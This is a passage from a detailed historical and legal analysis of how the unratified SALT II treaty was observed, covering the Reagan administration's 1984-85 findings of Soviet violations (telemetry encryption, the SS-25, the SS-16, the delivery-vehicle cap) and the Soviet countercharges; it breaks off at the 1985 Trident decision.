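The treaty was already in trouble in May 1979, when the Senate's Republican leader, Howard Baker, and an influential Democrat, Henry Jackson, both predicted that the Senate would amend it, according to the newspaper report *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* (Papers Past). In July the US ambassador in Moscow, Malcolm Toon, told senators that such amendments would amount to a renegotiation, which the Soviet government might refuse. He said that outright rejection would end the SALT process "for the foreseeable future", according to the hearings published as *The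 SALT II Treaty* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1979).

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December led Carter to ask the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay consideration of the treaty. Announcing the request on January 3, 1980, the White House (1980) called a debate "inappropriate at this time", but said that Carter still believed ratification to be in the country's interest. Because Carter still wanted to ratify, he had not made clear that the United States would stay out of the treaty, so the object-and-purpose obligation survived the delay.

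Later in 1980, Carter announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the rest of that year, both states had a narrow legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as well as a wider political commitment to keep its terms.

In 1981 the Reagan administration announced that the United States would not ratify SALT II. This left the two countries with "only a political obligation" to respect the treaty's limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's treaty guide, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut "the SALT agreements" if Moscow showed equal restraint, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The plural "agreements" included the expired Interim Agreement as well as SALT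 II. The Soviet government responded with its own assurance.

### How much each pledge promised

The strictest wording dates from 1972, when the Soviet delegate to the SALT I negotiations, Vladimir Semenov, offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature. Before accepting, the American delegation stated its understanding that, until ratification, "neither side would take any action prohibited by the agreements" (meaning any they would prohibit once in force) unless one side gave notice that it did not intend to ratify. The Soviet delegation agreed. This "standstill" covered every prohibition in the two agreements, far more than the object-and-purpose obligation does, and it specified how it would end.

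| Date | Who | Undertaking | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1972 | Both delegations, jointly | Take no action that the SALT I agreements would prohibit once in force | Neither side gives notice that it will not ratify |
| September 1977 | Each government separately | Keep to the Interim Agreement during the SALT II talks | The other side does the same |
| 1980 | Carter and Brezhnev, separately | Comply with SALT II | Reciprocity |
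| May 1982 | Reagan | Do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements | Equal Soviet restraint |
| 1982 | Soviet government | Abide by SALT II, or something close to Reagan's formula | Probably American restraint |

Carter's 1980 promise was nearly as comprehensive as the standstill. Reagan's promise not to "undercut" the agreement was looser, because a government can depart from one clause without undercutting the whole if the departure is small or easy to reverse. American officials already drew this kind of distinction. Toon had testified in 1979 that no "militarily significant" Soviet violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, could escape detection. "Undercut" may have meant something similar. Washington already had a stricter formula from ten years earlier, so it probably chose the vaguer one deliberately.

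The content of the Soviet reply is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as an agreement to abide by the unratified treaty. NTI describes it as a statement "along similar lines" to Reagan's, which would mean that Moscow promised only not to undermine the treaty's terms.

In practice, neither government kept every term or demanded that the other do so. Under the treaty, each side was to have dismantled everything above the 2,250 ceiling by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 delivery vehicles at signature, and in July 1990, by its own count, it still had 2,484. NTI gives 2,504 as the Soviet maximum for that year and 2,250 as the American one. The Reagan administration made no complaint about the Soviet total in its January 1984 report. Both sides evidently treated the commitment as a freeze that forbade new weapons but did not require them to scrap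 old ones. The United States therefore never got the reduction that Vance had advertised in 1977, which would have required the treaty to be in force.

Parallel declarations can sometimes create a legal obligation. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) notes that two unilateral statements may amount to an agreement if their content is reciprocal. It also describes the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, in which the International Court of Justice held France to its declarations that it would stop atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The court required only that the declarations be public and made with an intention to be bound.

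The SALT statements were public, but they show little sign of an intention to be legally bound. Under the 1961 Act, a president could not obligate the United States in this way on his own. That restriction would not necessarily have excused a breach under international law, but it makes it unlikely that any president meant to take on a legal duty. State Department guidelines of 1976 also required the obligations in a binding agreement to be clearly specified and objectively enforceable, and a pledge not to "undercut" SALT hardly meets that standard. The Reagan administration never claimed that the pledges were legally binding, though the claim would have strengthened its case against Moscow.

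### The two-stage reasoning of January 1984

The fact sheet accompanying the 1984 report, reproduced by the Reagan Library, distinguishes legal from political violations of SALT II. For the years before the United States rejected the treaty in 1981, it counts only Soviet actions that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose as legal violations. After that, the United States observed a political commitment not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union said it would abide by the provisions. The fact sheet therefore treats Soviet actions "contrary to SALT II after 1981" as violations of a political commitment.

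The administration then sorted its three SALT II complaints by date. It found that Soviet encryption of radio signals from missile tests had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards. It called the suspected deployment of the SS-16, a banned missile, a "probable" violation of both. The third complaint, about tests of a new missile, the SS-X-25, concerned only the political commitment.

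The fact sheet does not draw the dividing line clearly. It gives no day for the American announcement, and its phrases "prior to 1981" and "subsequent to 1981" leave out 1981 itself. It also dates the no-undercut commitment from 1981, before Reagan's statement of May 1982, without identifying the assurance on which that date is based. The ambiguity hardly matters for a practice that lasted years, such as encryption, but a single missile test in the spring of 1981 would have been impossible to classify.

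The administration had raised its complaints with Soviet officials in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body in Geneva that the two governments had set up in 1972 to discuss compliance. The commission could not rule on the complaints, and neither government had to accept the other's account of what it had promised. This left the administration's reasoning open to several objections.

### "Undercut" and "contrary to"

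The fact sheet applies different standards to the two countries. It commits the United States not to "undercut" SALT II, but counts any Soviet action "contrary to" the treaty as a violation. The administration addresses the difference in one sentence: "The Soviets have told us they would abide by these provisions also."

If Moscow did promise to abide by the provisions, it was fair to hold Moscow to them, even though Washington had promised less. But the fact sheet neither quotes nor dates the Soviet statement, and the word "also" suggests that the two sides had made the same promise. If so, the administration had to show that each Soviet breach undercut the agreement, which it did not try to do.

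On January 27, 1984, the Soviet government accused the United States of breaking its own political commitment to SALT II. According to NTI, the Soviet government charged that the United States had failed to negotiate a ban on sea-launched and ground-launched cruise missiles, had circumvented the treaty by deploying cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe, and intended to break the rule allowing each side one new type of ICBM. The treaty's protocol had banned the deployment of long-range ground-launched cruise missiles, but only until the end of 1981, and the American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983. The Soviet government therefore had to rely on the clause against circumvention and the promise of further talks, which are among the vaguest parts of the package. These charges are the best support for reading the Soviet commitment to include the ban on obstructive encryption, because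 the Soviet government could not easily hold the United States to such vague clauses and maintain that its own promise left out the ban.

American conduct suggests otherwise. Reagan had made US restraint conditional on equal Soviet restraint. If that meant obeying every clause, his own report showed that the Soviets had not met the condition. He openly considered abandoning the treaty, according to NTI, but assured Congress that the United States was continuing to carry out its commitments. The administration may have chosen to overlook the Soviet failure for a time. It is at least as likely that officials did not think the violations serious enough to undercut the agreement. In that case, Washington applied a broader test when accusing the Soviets than when deciding how to respond.

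### Holding the other side to a treaty one has disowned

Reagan had refused to join SALT II, and he was now accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. His administration was more careful than it had to be, and did not claim that Soviet breaches after 1981 violated a legal obligation. A signatory's interim duty ends when that state disowns the treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists describes each country as "individually bound" until it had made its own intentions clear. The Soviet Union had never disowned the treaty, so a determined lawyer could have argued that its legal duty outlasted the American one.

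The administration was right not to try. The interim duty protects a treaty's prospect of ratification, and SALT II had none after 1981, because a treaty between two states cannot enter into force without both of them. It would also have been odd if the United States could free itself by rejecting the treaty while the Soviet Union stayed bound.

The political claim depends on the Soviet Union's promise rather than the treaty's legal status, and Moscow renewed that promise after it knew that the United States would not ratify. The State Department later addressed such promises when it explained the political declarations exchanged alongside the 1991 START treaty. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it said that a state may leave such an undertaking "without legal penalty", but until it does so "it has given a promise to honor that commitment". On that view, the American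 disavowal gave Moscow an excellent reason to withdraw its promise, but Moscow remained answerable because it did not do so.

Washington could not enlarge the Soviet promise through the fact sheet's summary of what the Soviets had "told us". The same limit had applied to statements each side made during the SALT I negotiations in 1972. The United States declared that it would regard mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the Interim Agreement's objectives, although the text did not ban them. The Soviet Union claimed a right to more submarines if America's allies built more, and the United States rejected that claim. Neither statement could add a term to the agreement without the other side's consent.

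### Object and purpose before 1981

For the earlier period, the administration needed to show more than that the Soviets had broken a clause. On Bradley's narrow reading of the interim duty, their actions had to undermine the treaty substantially, and the fact sheet never explains how they did. The SS-16 finding repeats the phrase "object and purpose" without giving a reason, and the encryption finding contains neither.

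Article I, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, states the treaty's aims but does little to identify its object and purpose. In it, the parties undertake to show restraint in developing new types of weapons and to adopt the "other measures provided for in this Treaty". If those words define the object and purpose, every clause is part of it, and signature binds a state almost as tightly as ratification, which would defeat the point of requiring both.

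The case against Soviet encryption was reasonable, because ratification could not give the United States measurements it had failed to collect from past missile tests. Several SALT II limits depended on such measurements, including the rule on new types of ICBM. If the Soviet Union had encrypted enough of the relevant data before 1981, the United States would have joined a treaty that it could not fully verify. The case against the SS-16 is weaker, because the Soviet Union could have withdrawn any deployed missiles on ratification, although nobody could have confirmed the withdrawal if the missiles had been hidden well enough.

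### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The same report treated the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) differently. Neither government had disowned the treaty, and the administration was seeking better verification measures for it. With the interim legal duty still in force, the fact sheet called Soviet underground tests above the treaty's limit a "likely violation of legal obligations under the TTBT".

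That wording overstates the case, since the treaty was not in force and bound nobody. The negotiating record also shows that exceeding the limit did not necessarily defeat the treaty's purpose, because the two sides had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A pattern of larger tests could defeat that purpose, because the cap was almost the whole content of the treaty and a state can dismantle a launcher but keeps what it learns from a test. The administration alleged excessive yields in "a number of tests", so its theory was plausible if its measurements were right, but it admitted that the evidence was ambiguous.

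Each government had separately stated that it would observe the 150-kiloton threshold, so the test ban was backed by a political commitment, as SALT II was. The administration could have charged a breach of that commitment by showing only that the tests exceeded the limit by more than the agreed allowance. The fact sheet mentions both statements but bases its finding on the legal obligation, whose breach was harder to prove and a more serious accusation.

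The comparison also shows why a president might leave an unwanted treaty unratified without renouncing it. When the administration said openly that it would not ratify SALT II, it gave up its legal grounds for objecting to anything the Soviet Union did afterwards. It had made no such statement about the test ban, so ten years after the signing it could still accuse Moscow of breaking the law. But the legal duty behind that accusation also bound the United States throughout those years without a Senate vote, and this constitutional problem led Bradley to read the duty narrowly.

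## 1984 and 1985: the US findings on Soviet conduct under SALT II

The Reagan administration reported to Congress on Soviet compliance in January 1984, February 1985 and December 1985. Its main charges under SALT II were that the Soviet Union had encrypted signals from its missile tests, tested a second new type of ICBM, kept a banned missile at a test range, and deployed more missile launchers and bombers than it had promised. All four charges concerned the Soviet political commitment, and the charges about encryption and the banned missile also concerned the interim legal duty that applied before 1981.

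The promise had no legal force, but the text behind it was extremely exact. NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979) reproduces the treaty with its many agreed statements and common understandings, which cover such matters as when a bomber stops counting as a bomber. Within the overall ceiling of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, later 2,250, the treaty set narrower limits:

- 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can strike separate targets) and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
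- within the 1,320, 1,200 launchers of missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be for ICBMs

Only one of the four charges concerned a numerical limit of this kind. The other three concerned which types of missile each side could build and what it could conceal.

### Encrypted telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel consumption to engineers on the ground. These signals are called telemetry. The other side can also listen to them and use them to work out how heavy the missile is and how much it can carry.

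Article XV of SALT II banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". An attached common understanding allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry, but barred it from deliberately denying telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". Encryption was therefore a breach only if it hid something the other side needed to check compliance with one of the treaty's limits.

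Some cases would have been easy to judge. The treaty did not limit the accuracy of warheads, so the Soviet Union could encrypt data that bore only on accuracy. It did limit how much a missile could carry, so encrypting the data needed to calculate a missile's payload was a problem. But whether the United States needed a particular signal also depended on what it could learn from its radars and satellites, which it kept secret. *SALT Shakers*, a press article from the period, blames both governments for the vague formula, because both wanted to keep the right to encrypt and a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities.

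The same difficulty blocked a settlement in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials asked the Americans to name the telemetry channels they needed for verification. As of September 1985 the United States had refused, according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an interagency paper on instructions for the commission's next session. The United States had instead asked the Soviets to end all encryption or return to their practice of June 1979, when the treaty was signed.

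Ending all encryption would have gone well beyond what the treaty required. Returning to 1979 practice was a better proposal because both sides could identify that benchmark without the United States disclosing what information it needed. But the treaty did not freeze encryption at the 1979 level, so a Soviet increase was not automatically a breach.

In January 1984 the administration found, without qualification, that Soviet telemetry encryption was a violation, and it reaffirmed that finding in February 1985. The Reagan Library fact sheet does not indicate how much telemetry the Soviet Union encrypted, or which limits the United States could no longer check. *SALT Shakers* supports part of the charge and reports "little doubt" that Soviet encryption had increased significantly since 1981. That increase is better evidence of a political breach than of the earlier legal breach, because the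 legal charge had to be based on Soviet conduct in roughly the first eighteen months after signature.

The US charge that Soviet encryption impeded verification was probably sound, but nobody outside the two governments could check it. In January 1984, US officials had usable data on the warhead weight of the new Soviet missile, the SS-25, from only one test, which suggests that encryption was doing real harm. A year later, they called their evidence that the missile was a new type "convincing". A Soviet negotiator could fairly have asked how encryption had impeded verification if the Americans were so sure. The best reply is that encryption can hinder verification without preventing it, and that the Americans had needed two years of Soviet tests to become certain.

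### The SS-25 and the five percent rule

SALT II allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile was a new type if it differed from every ICBM flight-tested by May 1, 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

One such difference was enough. Throw-weight is roughly the useful load a missile carries. The treaty defined it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the warheads in their protective shells), the devices that aim or release them, and any decoys or other aids for penetrating defenses.

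According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, but the Soviets refused. The two sides compromised on one new type each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile. A member of the American negotiating team later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the qualitative limits that Washington had wanted.

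The Soviet Union declared the SS-24, a missile comparable to the MX, as its one new type. In February 1983 it began flight-testing a smaller, solid-fuel missile with a single warhead, which the Americans called the SS-X-25 and, once it was operational, the SS-25. Moscow maintained that this missile was a permitted modernization of the SS-13, an ICBM from the 1960s. The Soviets designated it the RS-12M, as a version of the RS-12, their name for the SS-13. The United States rejected the claim because of the difference in throw-weight, according to an official description published by the State Department.

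*Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will* reported in June 1985 that American officials believed the SS-13 had only half the throw-weight of the SS-25. On that estimate, the new missile exceeded the old one by 100 percent, twenty times the permitted margin. The Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. For the SS-25 to pass the test, the SS-13's throw-weight had to be at least 95 percent of the SS-25's, or nearly double the American estimate. That would have been a very large error, though a conceivable one, particularly if the two sides disagreed about which parts at the top of an old missile counted toward its throw-weight.

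The Soviet Union's own figures later undercut its defense that the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13. In the data it declared for START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, it gave a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, a difference of 67 percent. The five percent rule would have allowed a modernized SS-13 at most 630 kilograms. The difference was smaller than the Americans had estimated, so Moscow may have been right that they had put the SS-13's throw-weight too low. SALT II's rules for measuring throw-weight might have produced somewhat different numbers from START I's, but probably not different enough to reduce 67 percent to five.

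Some analysts at the time were less sure. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition of a new type imprecise and reported that a loophole might allow the missile. The definition gives precise percentages, but it is weak because the two sides did not agree on figures for the older missiles to which those percentages applied. Their shared data base recorded how many launchers and bombers each side had, but not how much any missile weighed or carried.

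The administration also charged that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type. If an existing type of single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, the treaty required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. A missile able to carry 1,000 kilograms, for example, needed a reentry vehicle of at least 500 kilograms. Without this rule, a state could test a missile with one light warhead and plenty of spare capacity, then quickly add more warheads. The administration had only one usable test, from which it found that the SS-25's reentry vehicle was too light.

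This was a clever argument because the half-weight rule depends only on the missile being tested, so raising the estimate for the SS-13 would not have helped the Soviet Union against it. But the two charges could not both be true. The half-weight rule applied only to existing types, so if the SS-25 was a new type, it could not also have broken that rule.

The 1984 fact sheet makes the second charge conditional, with the words "even if we were to accept the Soviet argument". Reagan's messages to Congress left out this condition. In January 1984 he listed a violation of "a rule concerning ICBM modernization" alongside a probable violation of the limit on new types. In his public message of February 1, 1985, he listed both as violations (Reagan Library, 1985). Members of Congress who read only the messages would have counted two breaches for one missile.

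At the start of the commission's spring 1985 session, the Soviet side announced, as a gesture of "good will", that it had deployed 18 mobile launchers for the missile. In June a Soviet government statement again denied that the country had a second new type of missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

American officials did not always keep to the administration's distinction between a treaty and a promise. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept to it when he confirmed the deployment, calling it an "unquestionable violation of the assurances given to us under the SALT II accord", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. But the Pentagon's 1986 edition of *Soviet Military Power* reported a "clear violation of the SALT II Treaty", as though the treaty had been in force.

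### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

SALT II banned one Soviet missile by name, the SS-16, a light ICBM that could travel on a mobile launcher and was therefore much harder to count than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 during the treaty's term. It also promised not to produce the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle.

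The administration suspected that some SS-16s were deployed at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. In January 1984 it publicly cited only "the activities at Plesetsk" as evidence. Reagan's secret directive of February 6, 1985 described these as mobile missile activities in four areas historically associated with the SS-16. The treaty names Plesetsk as one of the two Soviet ICBM test ranges, so missile equipment there proved little. The administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" in both years and found only a probable violation.

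By September 1985, American officials had raised the matter in six successive sessions of the commission. The Soviet side answered that it had no SS-16s in its operational missile forces, that it had not produced, tested or deployed the missile since signing SALT II, and that it was doing nothing contrary to the treaty.

The phrase "since the signing" does not cover any SS-16s that were already at Plesetsk in June 1979. American negotiators apparently saw this gap, because they pressed for the location and fate of the missiles that existed at signature. The date also matters for the charge because Article XI gave a state up to six months after entry into force to dismantle banned weapons, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments had also come to treat their commitment as a freeze on new weapons that did not require them to scrap old ones.

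On that understanding, sending SS-16s to Plesetsk in 1980 would have been a clear breach, but leaving missiles that had been there since 1978 might not have been. The administration could have replied that a missile kept ready to fire is still deployed, whenever it arrived. The fact sheet does not address whether keeping old missiles there was forbidden. Its word "probable" reflects doubt about whether the missiles were there.

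According to the CIA document, the Office of the Secretary of Defense argued in 1985 that the Soviets were replacing the SS-16 at Plesetsk with the SS-25. It did not consider exchanging a probable violation for a clear one to be corrective action, and it wanted to keep pressing the charge. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American commissioner preferred to leave the matter alone until analysts had evaluated recent intelligence. The Director of Central Intelligence noted that the Pentagon's interpretation was one of several possible.

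A secret December report to Reagan included signs that the SS-16s were probably being removed, according to Gertz's *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (1986), a Washington Times article based on a leak. A later presidential directive, published by the State Department, nevertheless stated that the December findings showed the Soviets "had not taken any actions to correct their noncompliance". For the SS-16, that is true only if one accepts the Pentagon's view that replacing the missile with the SS-25 cancelled out its removal.

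### A ceiling of 2,504

The administration's numerical charge was that the Soviet Union had exceeded 2,504 delivery vehicles, the number Moscow had declared at signature. No article of SALT II sets that limit; the treaty's ceilings were 2,400 and 2,250. According to the classified report of February 7, 1985, which the CIA document quotes, the US government "interprets the Soviet commitment to abide by SALT II" as including a cap at the existing level, and it found that the Soviet Union had broken this commitment.

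This was a reasonable way to apply an unratified treaty. The first cut, to 2,400, was to begin on the day the treaty entered into force, and a state that had promised to respect the treaty could hardly claim the right to move further above its ceilings before then. The Soviet side also seems to have accepted the cap. It told the commission that the levels of 1979 "had never been exceeded", when it could have answered that it had never promised a cap.

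The dispute concerned as many as 30 old Soviet airplanes. The Soviet Union was adding new bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles and had to remove something else to stay within its total. In a letter of August 5, 1985, the Soviet commissioner wrote that his country had converted older Myasishchev bombers, which NATO called Bisons, into refueling tankers. He said the conversions followed the practice used before SALT II, and that the Soviet Union was now destroying some of the tankers as they wore out. American intelligence agencies agreed that a small number of Bisons had become tankers but assessed that others on the Soviet list were still bombers.

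The treaty's text favored the Americans. A weapon counted until its owner dismantled, destroyed or converted it under procedures to be agreed in the commission. For bombers, those procedures had to rest on "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that the airplane could no longer serve as a bomber. The two governments had never completed such procedures, so strictly speaking even a genuine tanker conversion after 1979 did not remove a Bison from the count. The Soviet Union did have one precedent in its favor, because the treaty recognized 31 Bisons as tankers at signature and gave Moscow until six months after entry into force to make them visibly different from bombers.

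By 1985, the procedures were missing partly because the United States had chosen not to complete them. The State Department wanted to negotiate them and calculated that the result could force Moscow to scrap up to 30 Bisons or an equal number of other weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs refused, arguing among other things that completing the procedures could signal that the United States meant to observe the treaty for years despite Soviet violations. They also objected to giving Moscow anything in return for reductions it was already required to make.

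The agencies' draft had the American commissioner state that the United States did not accept that Bisons had been converted into tankers, even though its analysts believed that a few had been.

The administration left this charge out of its public message of February 1985. It had evidently decided to publish it by the end of the year, since the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance*, which appears to be the public version of the December report, has a section headed "Strategic Nuclear Delivery Vehicle Limits." According to Gertz, the secret version put the Soviet total at 2,522 to 2,544. (The newspaper called these warheads, but the Soviet Union had many thousands of those, and the figures make sense only for launchers and bombers.) That was 18 to 40 over the cap of 2,504, an excess of at most 1.6 percent. The excess could hardly have affected the strategic balance,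 and it depended on how a few dozen aging airplanes were classified. If the American count was right, it was still a breach, because the cap allowed no margin for error.

### How the findings hardened

The 1984 fact sheet uses several grades of finding without defining them. Officials called the SS-25 evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the violation "probable". They also called the SS-16 violation "probable", but said they could not reach a definitive conclusion. They reported ambiguous evidence and no definitive conclusion for Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kilotons too, but called that violation "likely". It is unclear whether "likely" was meant to be weaker than "probable", stronger or the same.

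| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new type | Probable violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-16 at Plesetsk | Probable violation | Probable violation | Probable violation, with signs of removal |
| More than 2,504 launchers and bombers | Not raised | Violation, in the classified report only | Violation |
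| Krasnoyarsk radar (Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty) | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation |

No grade in the table fell. Officials upgraded the SS-25 finding because another year of flights had produced better data, which is a good reason. Their reasons for upgrading the finding on Krasnoyarsk, a large radar under construction in Siberia, were more mixed. They cited continued construction and the lack of "credible alternative Soviet explanations". It is fair to ask a government bound by a treaty or pledge for an explanation, and to think worse of it if the explanation is poor. But a poor explanation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and readers cannot tell from the word "violation" which kind of evidence supports a finding.

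In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a finding about which the administration had been almost certain. Its finding of a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was probably wrong. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that Soviet tests were consistent with that limit. This suggests that the administration's grades of certainty were informative, even if nobody had defined them.

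Reagan's February 1985 directive, which covered nineteen issues, added several weaker grades of finding. It described some evidence on missile defenses as "insufficient" or as showing an "ambiguous situation", and one program as a "potential violation". Officials put a finding on the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile in a separate annex because it was so sensitive. The CIA document calls that finding a "technical violation".

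The directive also judged that the Soviet Union had "acted in a manner inconsistent with its political commitment" by temporarily sending Backfire bombers to Arctic bases. The Backfire was a medium-range bomber outside SALT II's ceilings, but in a statement accompanying the treaty, the Soviet Union had promised not to increase the bomber's radius of action enough to strike the United States. The directive does not explain how acting inconsistently with a commitment differs from violating it. It may have used the milder phrase because the Soviet Union had moved the bombers without modifying them. Soviet officials replied that the Backfire could not reach the continental United States from anywhere in the Soviet Union.

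The Backfire case also shows how fragile a finding can be when the gap between the estimate and the limit is smaller than the margin of error. Brezhnev had told the Americans that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. The classified report of February 1985 cited evidence of a rate "slightly more than 30 per year" but noted ambiguities in the data. By September, American analysts put production for 1984 and early 1985 at about 28 a year, plus or minus several aircraft, though they still believed it had exceeded 30 in earlier years. An estimate that uncertain could neither establish nor rule out a breach of one or two aircraft.

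The administration also quietly changed the date from which it said Soviet encryption had broken a political commitment. In January 1984 it wrote "subsequent to 1981", and in February 1985 it wrote "since 1982", which fits Reagan's no-undercut promise of May 1982. The correction made the political charge easier to defend, though 1981 still fell outside both the legal and the political charge.

### The senators' longer lists

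Members of Congress circulated much longer lists of violations than the administration's, and critics of arms control often cited the two together. On February 1, 1984, James McClure, a Republican senator from Idaho, placed a list in the Congressional Record in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984). He counted more than forty Soviet violations of arms control agreements, including twelve of SALT II, while the administration had examined three SALT II issues.

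Senator McClure was more specific and more certain than the administration where their lists overlapped. The administration found SS-16 deployment probable and gave no number, while McClure wrote of the "covert deployment of 100 to 200". He also wrote that the Soviet Union encrypted 95 to 100 percent of the telemetry from several missiles. Unlike the administration, he charged the Soviet Union with failing to reduce its forces to 2,400 and then 2,250 delivery vehicles. Those reductions would have been required only if the treaty had entered into force, and the United States had declined to ratify it.

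Some of the items on McClure's list later appeared in official findings in a milder form, so the whole list should not be dismissed. He alleged that the Soviets were building 32 to 36 Backfires a year, and in 1985 the US government found evidence of slightly more than 30. But he does not state how confident he was in each item, and he places minor disputes about definitions beside serious charges. In October 1984 Reagan forwarded to Congress a study that the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament had prepared independently. In September 1985 senators sent Reagan another set of allegations, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985). Neither the study nor the letter was a finding by the US government.

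In a cover note to the September 1985 paper, a CIA official described the executive branch as "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the commission. The agencies argued mostly about which charges to press and how, and much less about the findings themselves. Most wanted to stop discussing the SS-16, but Soviet negotiators would not have known this because the US presented a single position in Geneva.

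### Soviet countercharges

Moscow answered the first American report within days, and by McClure's count it made at least twenty charges of its own. Several mirrored the American ones. The Soviet government accused the United States of testing nuclear devices above 150 kilotons, letting radioactive debris cross its borders, building radars that could support a nationwide missile defense, and concealing work on its missile silos. It also complained that Washington was publicizing matters the two sides had agreed to discuss confidentially. The State Department called the charges "baseless" and a "familiar list".

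The weakest of the SALT II countercharges, judged by the treaty's text, concerned Midgetman, a small American ICBM that would have been a second new type after the MX. The treaty restricted flight-testing and deployment but not earlier research, and Midgetman was still being designed. The State Department added that the missile would not be ready to fly until after December 31, 1985, when SALT II would have expired. Planning to test it after that date did not breach the treaty.

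The charge that the United States had circumvented the treaty by placing cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe was harder to answer. The State Department replied that American negotiators had told the Soviets that the circumvention clause would not change existing cooperation with allies, and had repeated this publicly after the treaty was signed. This shows what the United States thought it was promising, but not that the Soviet Union agreed. One side's statement could not narrow the clause, just as the American statement on mobile missiles in 1972 could not widen the SALT I agreement.

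The Soviet Union mostly ridiculed the December 1985 report. TASS called the charges a "fresh anti-Soviet song and dance" about "so-called violations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

The most substantial Soviet complaint concerned shelters that the United States had put over Minuteman silos while working on them in the 1970s. The Soviet government suspected that the shelters hid the conversion of silos for single-warhead missiles into silos for missiles with MIRVs. The State Department answered that the shelters had protected the work from the weather, and that the United States had fully explained them to the Soviets at the time and had converted no silos. It also pointed out that the United States had modified the shelters after the Soviets complained, and had stopped using them in early 1979 when the work ended.

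SALT II, signed a few months later, banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. The shelter dispute was easier to settle than the one over encryption. The Soviet Union could object to a visible cover without revealing much about its satellites, but the Americans could not say which encrypted signals they needed without telling the Soviets which ones to hide.

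## 1985 to 1987: the US response and the end of SALT II observance

The United States stayed within SALT II's limits for almost three years after January 1984, when it first publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. It pressed its complaints in private and gave the Soviet Union time to correct its conduct before announcing that it would stop observing the limits. Six months after the announcement, it exceeded one of them.

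### Complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission

American officials took most of their SALT complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. Under Article XVII of the treaty, printed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the two sides were to use the commission to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", exchange information voluntarily, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, and maintain their shared database. Article XVII never took effect, but the commission was older than the treaty, and the two governments kept using it.

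The article set no deadline for answering a complaint, and the commission could not impose a settlement. Reagan told Congress in March 1987 that the United States had raised its findings of Soviet SALT II violations in the commission and through other channels for three years, and that the Soviet Union had not corrected any of them. The United States was partly to blame for the deadlock because it had refused to specify the telemetry it needed or to finish the procedures for converting bombers.

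### June 1985: continued observance, with conditions

In 1985, the United States had to decide whether to stay within the SALT II limits as it built new submarines. The seventh Trident submarine, which carried 24 missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), was due to begin sea trials that autumn and would take the country over the limit of 1,200 launchers for such missiles. To stay within the limit, the United States had to scrap an older Poseidon submarine or 14 land-based missiles, according to *Treaties*, a Los Angeles Times editorial that urged Reagan to keep to the treaty.

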